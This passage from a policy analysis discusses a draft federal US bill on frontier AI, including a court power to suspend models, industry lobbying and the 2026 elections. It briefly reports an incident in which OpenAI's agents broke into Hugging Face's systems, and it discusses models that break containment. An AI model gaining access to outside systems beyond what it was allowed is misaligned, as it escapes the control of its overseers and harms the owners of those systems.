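Mowshowitz pointed out that, under the workplace law, the Labor Secretary can get a temporary court order, lasting up to five days, without first notifying the employer, so the government can stop the danger before arguing the case. The draft would be closer to Cimino's comparison if a judge could issue a similar order for an AI model. A mistaken five-day suspension would cost a company some revenue, but a week of legal argument while a model was helping someone attack a power grid might do far more harm.

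Cimino said the damage and casualty thresholds came from existing California law. Mowshowitz objected that an incident like the July break-in, in which OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems, would not trigger anything. He overstated this, because the draft requires only a risk of large harm, and Cimino said developers would have to report a model that broke containment and got into outside systems. But the break-in would probably not have been enough for a judge to stop the model.

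Cimino also said that the draft let a court halt a model its developer used only internally, which Mowshowitz called a big improvement on earlier rules. Anthropic promised to rewrite its wording on state law, which it admitted was "not precise enough", to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. Cimino added that the draft already preserved states' common law on liability. If so, people injured by a careless developer could still sue for negligence, although the draft would give the government no such claim.

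### What the companies would accept

Anthropic would accept a federal power to stop a model, along with compulsory tests, disclosure and outside evaluation. The company's description of its bill does not include a general duty of care. Anthropic proposed more in July 2024, when its plan included shared liability for catastrophes.

OpenAI now supports binding rules too. On June 2 it published a blueprint for a federal framework, including a plan to write recent and pending state laws into federal law, which it called "reverse federalism", according to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). In September Reuters reported that the company was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. OpenAI had warned in 2024 about a patchwork of state laws, but by 2026 it was proposing state laws as a model for Congress. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois require plans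 and reports, however, so copying them would not create a duty of care.

The two companies' proposals suggest that the preference for federal rules was sincere, at least at OpenAI, and that it was accompanied by a preference for lighter rules. The history of the bill that became the FRONTIER Act also suggests this. The bill's June draft included a three-year freeze on state laws, which was much of what the industry had been asking for, yet industry groups were among those that opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

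Resistance to outside checks seems to have softened. In 2025 California legislators dropped audits from SB 53 to satisfy opponents. But in September 2026 Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said that both large developers and safety advocates supported the ideas of disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). He was describing broad agreement, and the companies might still dispute the details of any particular audit.

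Google's position is less clear. It belongs to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which wants a single national standard. The association's economist estimated in 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast noted that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. It also covers all state AI laws, most of which have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so it is a poor argument against a duty of care that would apply to only a few developers. The association was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act, but that doesn't show that it or Google opposed the bill.

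Andreessen Horowitz objected that SB 53 regulated how companies develop AI, an objection that applies equally to the three federal proposals. The firm's complaint about differing state laws would not apply to a federal law that replaced them.

The industry also spent heavily on the elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, the political fund that opposed Alex Bores. His support is in some tension with OpenAI's call for mandatory rules, although he gave his own money, not the company's.

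Meta committed $65 million to politics and then took back $25 million, according to the journalist Teddy Schleifer, whom Mowshowitz quoted. Schleifer called the refund unusual. Mowshowitz saw it as a sign that the politics had turned against the industry. That is plausible, but Meta could have lost confidence in its campaign without changing its mind about regulation.

### After the November elections

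The Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined the two subjects, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers, so many may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than bioweapons.

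Scott Wiener won the San Francisco House seat that Nancy Pelosi, a critic of SB 1047, had held. He had campaigned for independently verified safety standards, fines for companies that violate them and protection for whistleblowers. Opponents had told him that such rules belonged in Congress, where he will now be able to press for them.

The Senate talks had not produced a bill by the end of November. Cruz told the Associated Press that he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. Democrats had not agreed on a first step. Schumer's spokeswoman promised comprehensive legislation, while Senator John Hickenlooper wanted a separate committee on AI. In September, Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December House vote. By December 1, Trahan was rewriting the bill for a House that her party would control.

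President Trump still has a veto. Overriding it takes two thirds of each house, so if every member voted, the Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators just to end debate on most bills. Cimino observed that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not also limit regulation. Trahan's revision would remove the provision that overrides stronger state laws, and those members will probably ask to keep it.
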